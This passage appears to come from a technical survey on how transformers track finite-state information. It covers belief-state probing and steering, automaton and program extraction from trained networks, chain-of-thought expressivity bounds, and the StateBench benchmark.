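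These representations don't have to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also note that they didn't test whether the network has a circuit for updating beliefs, so their experiments establish only that the information is present. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention helps update beliefs by moving information within the space of beliefs.

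Later experiments extended the finding to more complicated data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a transformer trained on two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the belief about each process separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text whose generation was influenced by eight hidden states. A linear map recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained network, but a control network whose training data contained the eight states just as often came within about 0.08 of its R². Much of a good score can therefore come from recognising the current state from recent text, without learning which states tend to follow which.

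### Changing a language model's beliefs

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, with no training on that process and no other information about it. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the belief states from later positions with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

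These high scores need careful interpretation. For comparison, Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences of independent random letters and calculated the belief that the original process would assign to the last few letters. A probe recovered even this belief surprisingly well for three of the four example processes. A model's vectors contain a lot of information about recent letters, and a linear probe can apparently assemble much of a belief from it. On most of the 40 processes, though, scores were higher for real sequences than for random ones once the calculation included enough letters.

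They also changed the beliefs directly. Using a linear map from beliefs to the model's vectors, they subtracted the vector for the current belief and added the vector for another at the last ten positions of the text. This moved the model's next-letter prediction towards the one the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief didn't produce the same shift. Interventions in the last third of the layers worked best, and the resulting predictions were sometimes as accurate as those of the unmodified model.

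Each belief determines a next-letter prediction, so changing the belief can also change the prediction. To separate the two, Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs in directions that leave the next-letter prediction unchanged. Probes could still find the altered belief in later layers. It is unresolved whether the altered belief also affects the model's predictions for letters further ahead.

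## Extracting automata and programs from trained transformers

The tests on the cup game compared each network with four algorithms that Li and colleagues had listed beforehand. A network that used another method might match none of their signatures, or match one by coincidence. Other researchers try to recover a complete description of what a trained network computes, without starting from a list of candidates. Some extract a finite automaton that reproduces the network's answers, while others extract a short program whose lines correspond to parts of the network.

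### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm reconstructs an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which the two automata disagree.

L* records the answers in a table with prefixes as rows and endings as columns. Each entry shows whether the automaton accepts the prefix followed by the ending. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because the automaton accepts some ending after one prefix but not after the other. L* treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state until a later query distinguishes them.

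Suppose the unknown language is (ab)*. L* starts with only the empty ending. The language contains the empty string and ab but not a, b or aa, so two states seem to be enough. But in the two-state automaton that L* builds, b leads out of the accepting state and a second b leads back, so the automaton accepts bb. The equivalence query returns this string, and L* adds b and bb to its prefixes. This creates a contradiction, because a and b have the same row, but appending b to each gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. L* therefore adds b as a second ending.

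| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| b | reject | reject |

The three rows are the three states of the correct automaton. Adding a letter to the prefix of any row produces a row that is already in the table (aa, for example, has the same row as b), so the table also gives all the transitions.

When the target is a neural network instead of an automaton, a membership query means running the network on a string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can check a network on every string. In 2018, Gail Weiss and colleagues found a workaround for recurrent networks. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and use one sample vector from each region to find which region the next symbol leads to. This gives a second, rougher automaton, which they compare with the one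 L* proposes. If the two disagree, either the proposed automaton doesn't match the network, and L* receives a counterexample, or a region is too large and has to be split.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024) adapted this method to transformers in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*. A transformer gives an output at every position, so they extracted Moore machines, automata that produce an output in each state. The table contains these outputs instead of "accept" and "reject". They replaced the hidden vector with the last layer's vector at the end of the string, after layer normalisation.

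A string's final vector determines the network's current output. But later positions don't take that vector as input, so two strings with the same final vector may still produce different outputs when the same symbols are appended to both. An extracted machine therefore describes the network's behaviour but doesn't show that the network updates a state.

### A missing error state

Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers for each language, each with one layer, four heads and a width of 16, on strings of 32 symbols. They first repeated Bhattamishra and colleagues' task, in which the network is trained only on strings from the language and predicts which symbols can legally come next.

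For (ab)*, the networks got every test string of about 100 symbols right, but the extracted machine had two states instead of three because it lacked the error state. An illegal symbol leaves the machine's state unchanged, so its state depends only on the last symbol. After an a, the next legal symbol is b, and after a b, it is a. This machine is the walk between walls with two places, where a is a step right and b is a step left.

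The training strings contain no illegal symbols, so training doesn't determine what the network should do after one. The usual score misses errors made after that point, because it counts a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol in it as illegal, and ignores all later predictions. On random strings of about 100 symbols, the networks had a perfect score for whole strings, but the F1 score of their individual predictions (1 is perfect) was 0.045 when compared with the correct machine and 1.000 when compared with the extracted machine.

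A network that reads only the last symbol could have achieved the perfect 2020 result on (ab)*, so that result is weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Correct machines from unreliable networks

To avoid this problem, Adriaensen and Maene also trained networks to output the state after every symbol of random strings. This time the method usually recovered exactly the right machine, even from networks that failed on longer strings. The table gives the agreement between network and extracted machine on random strings, again as an F1 score averaged over three networks.

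| Task | States found | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s so far? | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| first symbol a 1? | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| walk with three places | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| (ab)* | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (aa)* | 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| parity | 2 (one run timed out) | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

The extraction stops when no more conflicts are found between its two automata, and with so few states this can happen after only short strings have been checked. Extracting a correct parity automaton therefore doesn't show that the network computes parity.

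Even perfect agreement between the extracted machine and the network on test strings can be misleading. A random string of ten symbols has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a valid beginning of a string in (ab)*, so nearly all the test strings for this language end in the error state. When Adriaensen and Maene gave their best network the legal string ababab…, its vectors pointed in the right directions only up to about length 10, then moved towards the direction for the error state. The extracted machine accepts such strings at any length, but the network stops recognising them well before 32 symbols, the length of its training strings.

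The networks did best when a few symbols were enough to determine the state. Adriaensen and Maene propose this as the condition under which a one-layer transformer learns a regular language and generalises to longer inputs. The decisive symbol may be at a fixed position, such as the first, or it may matter wherever it occurs, as a 0 does in checking whether a string contains only 1s. It may also be part of a reset, a short string that leads to the same state from every starting state. On the walk with three places, two steps in the same direction are a reset because they always end at the wall in that direction.

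The attention patterns fit this explanation. For the "only 1s" task, several heads attended strongly to 0s. For the three-place walk, separate heads attended to the current symbol and each of the two before it.

Such a network fails once the other symbols outweigh the decisive one. Given a 0 followed by a long run of 1s, the "only 1s" network classified the string as all 1s from position 54 onwards. The "first symbol" network made the same kind of error from position 132. Hahn's lemma predicts this, because the influence of a single symbol shrinks as the input grows. Random tests rarely reveal the error, since fewer than one random string in 10¹⁶ begins with a 0 and 53 ones.

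The network trained on the three-place walk has a different weakness. If the walker alternates between left and right, no reset occurs, and the place depends on how the walk began. On such input, the network confused two of the places before position 40. Adriaensen and Maene take their results on walks as evidence that one layer is enough where the construction of Liu and colleagues uses two. That is easy to accept for two places, because the last symbol determines the state. For three places, the network seems to have learned to detect recent resets, which works on most random strings but is not the same as tracking the walker.

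### Rewriting a network as a program

An automaton describes a network's behavior without showing how attention produces it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs instead. Their method, which applies to transformers built like GPT-2, first rewrites the entire network as a program and then removes as much of that program as possible.

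The programs are written in D-RASP, a variant of RASP that keeps the softmax. It has four main operations. "Select" computes attention scores, "aggregate" takes the weighted average, "element-wise" applies a function at each position, as a feedforward layer does, and "project" turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

The rewriting works by keeping apart what the residual stream adds together. Let t_i be a vector with a 1 in the place for the symbol at position i and zeros elsewhere, and let p_i mark the position in the same way. The first layer receives Et_i + Pp_i, where E and P contain the network's symbol and position vectors. If M combines the query and key matrices of a head, its score is

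(Et_i + Pp_i)ᵀ M (Et_j + Pp_j) = t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j.

Each of the four terms becomes a separate "select" line. The matrix EᵀME has one row and one column per symbol, so a researcher can read from it how strongly an a attends to a b. The original M acts on hundreds of coordinates with no individual meaning. Later layers work the same way, with one variable for each path information can take through the heads.

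Layer normalisation is an obstacle. The standard deviation it divides by depends on all the paths at once, which makes it impossible to separate them. The method therefore assumes that a fixed factor can replace the division:

γ(x − x̄)/√(σ²(x) + ε) + β → γ′(x − x̄) + β.

Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the entries of x, and γ′ no longer depends on x. If the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues train the constants γ′ and check how well the altered network matches the original.

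The complete program can be far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a network with one layer and four heads produces a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers and four heads produces a program of 16,201,616 lines.

### Cutting the program down

The second step removes lines by causal tests similar to activation patching. Each connection gets a gate that can replace its input with a constant, which is the same for every input string and so carries no information about the string. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the network's outputs close to the original while closing as many gates as possible. The method avoids writing out millions of lines by first pruning connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally the separate terms in the attention scores.

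It then tries to simplify what is left by splitting feedforward layers into functions of one variable each and replacing functions and matrices with standard ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the position just before". Where no standard operation fits, researchers have to work out the function from examples of its inputs and outputs. In the published programs, library operations replaced 34% of the selections but only 19% of the feedforward functions, so much of the interpretation still depends on human judgement.

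A program counts as successful if it reproduces the original network's predictions, including its mistakes, on at least 90% of test inputs. An input matches only if the predictions agree at every position that counted in training. For strings of 150 symbols, the 90% threshold corresponds to agreement at about 99.93% of positions if mismatches occur independently. The method picks the shortest successful program.

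Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrink to three lines. A head computes each symbol's frequency by averaging over the whole string, and the most frequent symbol gets the highest output score.

### Four lines for brackets of depth four

The formal-language networks again saw only valid strings and had to list all the legal next symbols at each step. One task used brackets nested up to four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. From a one-layer network with two heads, the method extracted a program of four lines. In ordinary notation, it computes the following at position i:

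1. f = (t_1 + … + t_i) / i
2. g = F(f)
3. scores = g
4. output = 1 / (1 + e^(−scores))

The program has no "select" line, so line 1 gives every position the same weight. The average f therefore contains the fractions of start symbols, a's and b's read so far. In line 2, a function F taken from the feedforward layer turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol, using three rules:

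- a is legal if the fraction of a's minus the fraction of b's is less than four times the fraction of start symbols;
- b is legal if there are more a's than b's;
- the string may end if there are equally many.

Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 converts them to numbers between 0 and 1, where anything above one half means "legal".

The start symbol occurs once, so its fraction is 1 divided by the number of positions. This fraction gives the network a unit for measuring depth, as these four points in the string aaaabbbb show.

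| Read after the start symbol | a's minus b's | 4 × start | a legal? | b legal? | End legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 4/5 | no | yes | no |
| aaaab | 3/6 | 4/6 | yes | yes | no |
| aaaabbbb | 0 | 4/9 | yes | no | yes |

After aaaa the two numbers are equal, so the network doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket. After one closing bracket it allows another a.

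This is simpler than the two-layer construction for the walk between walls, which has to correct for blocked moves. No move is blocked in a valid bracket string, so the running total is always right. The program also lacks the line in the C-RASP program for (ab)* that records past errors, so it would accept a string again after an error if the counts later balanced. The program extracted for (ab)* is even more limited, as it looks only at the current symbol. It confirms what the missing error state suggested, that networks trained only on valid strings can learn something much easier than recognising the language.

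The three rules are also a slightly idealised version of line 2, which researchers worked out from sample inputs. The rules are correct at every length, while the network was right on 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and chose the one that generalised best for each task. They counted it as generalising if it got at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols right. The tasks included algorithmic problems, such as sorting, counting and copying, and the 17 formal languages used in earlier work on C-RASP.

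| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Parity was one of the algorithmic tasks on which no network generalised. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that the failed decompilations are informative, since networks that don't generalise probably rely on heuristics that no short program captures. The pruning results partly support this, because most of the networks they couldn't decompile needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own outputs, even with ordinary layer normalisation left in place.

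But the inference is doubtful, because decompilation also failed on five formal languages on which a network generalised. One of them is the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method found programs for depths two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above would give a simple algorithm for depth three. The trained network solved the depth-three task perfectly up to length 150, but it failed the test because its layer normalisation could not be replaced with a fixed factor. The network may use a different algorithm, or the same one with normalisation as part of it.

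The assumption about normalisation also rules out some known algorithms. Chiang and Cholak used normalisation to make their parity network's predictions confident, and Merrill and Sabharwal used it to recover exact counts from averages. If a transformer learned such an algorithm in training, the method would reject it, however simple it was.

Another of the five is a version of the flip-flop. This failure agrees with theory, because the flip-flop has no C-RASP program, but the network was correct on every test string of length up to 150. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy, because they left out rare cases such as the sparse sequences on which Liu and colleagues had found errors.

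Test length also affects whether a network can be decompiled, because a program has to match the network up to length 150, including any erratic errors the network makes beyond its training length. The researchers took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest strings, and compared programs with them only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still destroyed nearly all agreement at these lengths.

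The link between decompilation and generalisation is also weaker when the random seed varies. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. At least three networks could be decompiled despite missing the threshold for generalisation, and at least three others passed the threshold but could not be decompiled.

Measuring how often an extraction method misses a program requires networks whose algorithm is already known. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, produces such networks by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. If a method fails on one of these networks, the method is at fault. Several groups have tried to recover programs from Tracr networks, and some have succeeded. This success may not carry over to networks trained in the ordinary way, because Tracr builds the weights to mirror the program, whereas gradient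 descent need not keep an algorithm's steps so separate.

A successful decompilation is much better evidence than a failed one. The program comes from the network's own weights, and the method replaces everything outside it with constants, so the remaining parts must be enough to produce the behaviour. This inference is somewhat weaker because the method retrains feedforward functions when it splits them. A successful decompilation also doesn't rule out a second mechanism in the network that does the same job.

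### Many attention patterns for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers can't identify a network's algorithm by looking at individual attention patterns or weight matrices. They again use brackets of limited depth, but with several types, so a network must also know which type to close next. A natural solution is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, as if reading the top of a stack. Researchers had found such heads in some trained networks.

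Wen and colleagues proved that other patterns work just as well. They consider two-layer networks in which the first layer has already worked out each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, a bracket x contributes

u(x) = exp(s_x)·v_x

to the attention sum, where s_x is its score and v_x its value vector with the mean of the entries removed. (Layer normalisation follows directly, so the denominator of the softmax makes no difference.) Under mild conditions, a network that predicts perfectly at every length must satisfy

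u(opening bracket) + u(matching closing bracket) = 0

for every matched pair, whenever the current symbol is a closing bracket.

If the sum were not zero, repeatedly inserting the same matched pair into a string would make the pairs' total contribution grow until, after normalisation, it outweighed the rest of the string. The correct prediction would stay the same, because matched pairs don't affect what may follow, but the network could no longer distinguish which opening bracket was still unmatched.

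This condition barely constrains the attention pattern. Even uniform attention can satisfy it if the value vectors of matching brackets are exact opposites. After "( [ ] [ ]", the two square pairs cancel and leave only the round bracket in the sum, so a feedforward network can determine that the next bracket to close is the round one. Wen and colleagues trained networks with uniform attention to more than 99% accuracy, and the attention maps alone give no information about how those networks match brackets.

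Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of two bracket types, nested at most four deep, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy at the training lengths. They compared attention patterns on one test string across 40 random initializations. The average squared distance between two patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When they fixed the first layer's output in advance, the distance fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on that output.

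The balance condition predicted performance better than the appearance of the attention maps did. Networks that came closer to satisfying it tended to be more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, around 16 times the training length. An extra training penalty discouraged networks from changing their predictions when a balanced block of brackets was placed before the string. This brought them closer to satisfying the condition and improved their accuracy on long strings.

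Wen and colleagues prove that two networks can share any given weight matrix and still compute different functions. The proof starts from a large random network and removes different sets of weights to approximate each function. One matrix therefore isn't enough to determine what a network computes. But these networks are very unlike trained ones, so the proof doesn't show how often inspecting one matrix would lead to a wrong conclusion in practice.

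This criticism applies to the attention maps for the nine-place walk, which Liu and colleagues compared with their construction by eye. It applies much less to activation patching or decompilation, which test how parts of a network affect its output, and Wen and colleagues write that their results don't contradict work on whole circuits. For example, the head in the depth-two bracket network gives a's and b's unequal weights, which looks like a faulty count on its own. The extracted program includes the later functions that compensate for this, and it matches the network perfectly up to length 150.

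Causal tests can show how much of the variety that Wen and colleagues found matters, though they don't remove it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent symbol. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten networks simplified to the same program. They also trained networks to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, and the seven networks they could decompile gave four different programs.

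## What changes when the model writes out intermediate states

A language model that generates text appends each symbol it produces to its input and then runs again on the longer string. If it writes intermediate states before it answers, it can use each state to compute the next. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Most of the transformers described so far do not receive their own output as input. Even those that output a state at every position computed all the states in one pass, so the state at position 5 could not use the one output at position 4.

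### One transition per pass

Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and the input lists five position swaps: 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3. A model that writes out the states produces the last column of this table, one row per pass.

| Pass | Latest state | Next swap | State written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE (the start) | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| 3 | BECDA | 3 and 4 | BEDCA |
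| 4 | BEDCA | 1 and 5 | AEDCB |
| 5 | AEDCB | 2 and 3 | ADECB |

Each pass has to find the latest state and the next swap, then look up the result. With 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, the lookup table has 1,200 entries however long the input is, so the depth needed for one pass doesn't grow. Each state the model writes adds another pass, so a 12-layer model that writes 1,000 states runs 12,000 layers in sequence.

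Within a single pass, a layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so no further layer can use a result that first appears at the top. If the model writes that result out as a token, the bottom layer receives it as input on the next pass. The TC0 limit on fixed-depth transformers still applies to each pass, but not to the whole sequence of passes.

### What a given number of written steps adds

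In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers that write out intermediate states can recognise every regular language. For each language, they construct a transformer with fixed weights that reaches the right answer after writing n + 1 symbols for an input of length n. They assume averaging hard attention, log precision and layer normalisation that can act on selected coordinates, but the transformer doesn't need positional encodings.

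The previous state is easy to find because it is the last symbol written. Finding the next input is harder, since the states come after the whole input. To write the fourth state, for example, the network has to go back to the fourth swap. In the construction, averaging heads compute 1/j at the j-th input and 1/t at the t-th written step. Layer normalisation turns these numbers into vectors of length 1, and the attention score between them is

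(1/(tj) + 1) / √((1/t² + 1)(1/j² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if j = t. At the fourth step, the five swaps score 0.857, 0.976, 0.997, 1 and 0.999, so hard attention selects the fourth. But the gaps shrink quickly. By about position 65, the neighbouring scores are so close to 1 that a standard 32-bit number can't represent the difference.

The power of a log-precision transformer depends on how many steps it writes:

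| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC0 |
| about log n | at most TC0 |
| about n | every regular language, and anything a Turing machine (the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory) can do in linear time |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

For log n steps, the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists an upper bound of TC0 for soft attention, somewhat tighter than the one Merrill and Sabharwal had proved. The tighter bound makes sense because such a short text has few possible versions. If each step writes one of two symbols, log₂ n steps can produce only n different texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel to find the one the transformer would write. A trace this short therefore doesn't help with tracking five cups unless TC0 equals NC1. At constant precision,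 the survey gives a bound of AC0, which also rules out parity.

Above n steps, allowing more steps always makes some additional problem solvable. For example, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. Finite automata don't need the extra steps. We would also like to know how far a trace can be shortened below n steps, but the proof technique doesn't work there.

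The constructions also differ in how realistic their attention and arithmetic are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that written steps give transformers the serial computation they otherwise lack. Their construction uses soft attention and constant precision, but takes on the order of t log t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Brösamle and Eckstein reduce the number of steps to a constant multiple of t by writing positions in binary, as in their automaton construction, but depth and width then grow with the logarithm of the maximum t. They know of only one construction where a single soft-attention network works at every length, and it needs exponentially many steps.

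### Why a trace for parity has to be long

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute parity with a trace much shorter than the input.

The proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes some input symbols so that each vector computed from the input depends on at most c of the symbols left free. A written symbol depends on what the H heads in each of L layers select, so fixing at most cHL more input symbols is enough to determine it. Suppose cHL is 50, and the network writes 1,000 symbols after an input of a million. Fixing at most 50,000 more input symbols determines the whole trace, including the answer. Most of the input is still free, and flipping any free symbol changes the parity but not the answer, so the network is wrong on some inputs. The trace must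 therefore grow in proportion to the input.

By the same argument, regular languages in AC0, such as the flip-flop and (ab)*, need no written steps in this model, while all others, including parity and the cup games, need a number of steps proportional to n. The bound holds even if the network's width and the set of symbols it can write grow with the input.

If the network may write only meaningless dots before its answer, no polynomial number of dots is enough for parity, although an exponential number is.

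These bounds depend on hard attention. Chiang and Cholak constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity without writing out any intermediate states, but they could not train a transformer to do so. Amiri and colleagues therefore leave open whether another model of attention allows a much shorter trace that transformers can also learn to produce.

Hahn and Rofin's work on sensitivity suggests why a full trace is easier to learn. Each step depends on only two symbols, the previous parity and the next input, so its average sensitivity is 2 at every length and the network doesn't need weights that fail when changed slightly.

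### Keeping the needed symbols close together

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorems don't show that training will find these procedures. Liu and colleagues made them much easier to learn by placing each state directly after the input that led to it. The network then needs only the last two symbols, the previous state and the new input, to predict the next state.

They also gave their transformer a recency bias, following a method by Ofir Press and colleagues that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. If the penalty is 2 per position and the scores are otherwise equal, the last two positions get at least 98% of the weight, no matter how long the input is.

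Unlike the ordinary transformers, this network stayed perfectly accurate on parity when the share of 1s differed from training. It updates its answer one bit at a time, so it never has to handle an unfamiliar count. It also made no errors on longer strings, for parity or nested brackets. Liu and colleagues changed both the format and the attention, so the result shows that the combination works but not how much each change contributes.

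### Neurons that distinguish states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied transformers that write out all the states after the input. They used three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, A4 combined with a counter modulo 5, and A5. Transformers that wrote out the states were almost perfect on all three, even when the sequence length was 100 times the number of layers. Ordinary transformers of the same size failed on long sequences, as did versions that ran the same layers repeatedly and versions that wrote uninformative pause symbols.

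Zhang and colleagues applied activation patching to individual heads and feedforward layers to find where a 12-layer network computes the next state. The first feedforward layer mattered at the position of the current input, and the last few at the position where the network writes the new state. The final feedforward layer produced most of the increase in the correct state's score.

They then looked at individual neurons, the hidden units of the feedforward layers. In A5, there are 3,600 combinations of an input and a previous state, and exactly 60 of them lead to each new state. For every neuron, they took the 60 combinations on which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 matched, a fairly low threshold, although random choice would match only about one. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the final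 layer this way. For 15.5% of the neurons, all 60 matched.

Two further measures compare the sets of neurons, N and N′, that are active on two different inputs:

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if both inputs lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if they lead to different states

Suppose two inputs lead to the same state, and one activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the other activates 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two sets share three of the five distinct neurons, so compression is 0.6. A network that behaves exactly like an automaton, with a separate set of neurons for each state, would score 1 on both measures.

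The trained networks scored close to 1 on both compression and distinction at every step, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks contain an automaton. High compression is better evidence for this than high distinction, since a network could write the same state using different neurons for different histories. High distinction is not very surprising, because the final layer has to separate the states to write the correct one.

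However, the neurons active at a given step made up only about a quarter of those assigned to the resulting state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses partly different neurons at different steps. An automaton applies the same transition function at every step, so the network only partly resembles one.

### Skipped, false and additional steps

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks could do without some of the written states by randomly omitting intermediate states from the training data. Linear probes could then decode the next three states from the vectors at a single position, with later states becoming decodable in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the probe for the state after it failed, which suggests that the network carries out up to three transitions in successive layers.

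Amiri and colleagues found a similar limit for parity. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols with only every k-th state written out, which worked up to about k = 3. Skipping states shortens the trace by a constant factor, which is consistent with the lower bound.

Another test replaced one of the written states with a false one. The network still predicted the next state almost perfectly when the false state was an earlier one, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when it was the latest. A network that computes each new state from the latest written state would behave this way. In a group, the same input never takes two different states to the same state, so updating a false state always gives a wrong result.

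Training on traces in which the latest state was wrong raised the accuracy to 89.6%. The network had learned to recover the true state from its internal vectors at an earlier position. This helps when someone changes a written symbol, but it may not help when the network itself makes a mistake, because its internal vectors might then hold the wrong state too.

Longer sequences were a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a network without position encodings on sequences of up to 20 inputs. It got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23, 9% at length 25 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

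The network probably fails on longer strings because it can't retrieve the current input. Some heads bring that input to the position of the latest state, and when the researchers blocked this connection, the accuracy of the probe for the current input fell from above 90% to almost zero. A network trained to find only the first 20 inputs may not be able to find the 25th. In Liu and colleagues' format, the next input is always in the same place relative to the state, and their network did work on longer strings. But the two studies differ in several other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

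If a model writes other text between its states, the latest state can be hard to find because the model has to ignore the earlier ones. This is the flip-flop task, on which standard transformers make occasional errors.

### Errors and costs over many updates

Suppose a model gets each transition right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 1,000 transitions right in a row is

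0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

For a 99% chance, it could make only about one error per 100,000 transitions. In a cup game, a wrong state stays wrong unless a later error cancels it, because no swap turns two different arrangements into the same one. In the flip-flop, the next write erases any earlier error. If one input in ten is a write, the final state would be right about 99% of the time at the same error rate.

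In practice, errors at different steps aren't independent. If they were, a network that gets 99% of sequences right at length 20 would get about 98.5% right at length 30. The network that Zhang and colleagues tested got none right at length 30, so its accuracy on individual steps must have fallen sharply beyond the training length.

Even a perfectly reliable trace takes time. The logarithmic construction handles 1,000 swaps with ten layers in a single pass, while a written trace needs at least 1,000 passes, run one after another. If every arrangement of five cups takes five tokens (the units of text that a language model writes), the trace is 5,000 tokens long. Amiri and colleagues expect their lower bound to eventually limit how far training can reduce the number of reasoning steps. They found that two reasoning models from around the start of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote traces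 for parity that grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

Long traces also take up context, the text that a model can attend to at once. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a method in which the model regularly writes a summary, deletes everything else and continues from the summary. For an automaton, the summary needs to contain only the current state and the inputs it hasn't yet processed. The number of written steps stays about the same, but the context required depends on the computation's memory needs rather than its length.

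In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that summarized their search trace reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole trace failed once it grew beyond a certain length. Larger models coped better with long traces, but increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

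## How pretrained and frontier language models do on finite-state tasks

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a small network on a single automaton. A language model has to learn state tracking from general text, and then recognise from the wording of a prompt that a task requires it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a benchmark that covers both situations. The researchers gave its tasks to networks trained on them, to pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and to commercial models released in September 2026.

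### One sequence at four levels

Each StateBench problem gives the starting values of 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 updates to them, and the model must give the final values. A program first generates a sequence of updates for the hardest level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. Each swap takes three updates because it copies values through a temporary variable. The program then makes a version for each easier level by replacing the copying steps.

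Suppose a = 38, c = 10 and the temporary variable t = 81, and the sequence swaps a and c. With arithmetic modulo 100, the four versions are:

| Level | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Final a, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general finite | t ← a | a ← c | c ← t | 10, 38 |
| solvable | t ← t + 57 | a ← a + 72 | c ← c + 28 | 10, 38 |
| aperiodic | t ← 38 | a ← 10 | c ← 38 | 10, 38 |
| r-trivial | t ← 81 | a ← 38 | c ← 10 | 38, 10 |

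In the r-trivial version, every assignment to a variable repeats its initial value, so any of them gives the answer. At the aperiodic level, the latest assignment gives the variable's final value, as in the flip-flop. At the solvable level, a model also has to add up the increments since the variable was last set to a constant. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of updates in the same places, so these factors can't explain a difference in accuracy between levels.

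The label "general finite" is slightly too broad, because swaps among only two or four variables generate solvable groups.

Every problem comes in six formats: program code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The last format imitates RULER, a benchmark for long texts. A model can choose among five possible final states or write the final state without being given options.

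### A recurrent layer that can swap

In the first set of experiments, the researchers trained transformers, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids of the two on StateBench problems. Each model had 275 million parameters.

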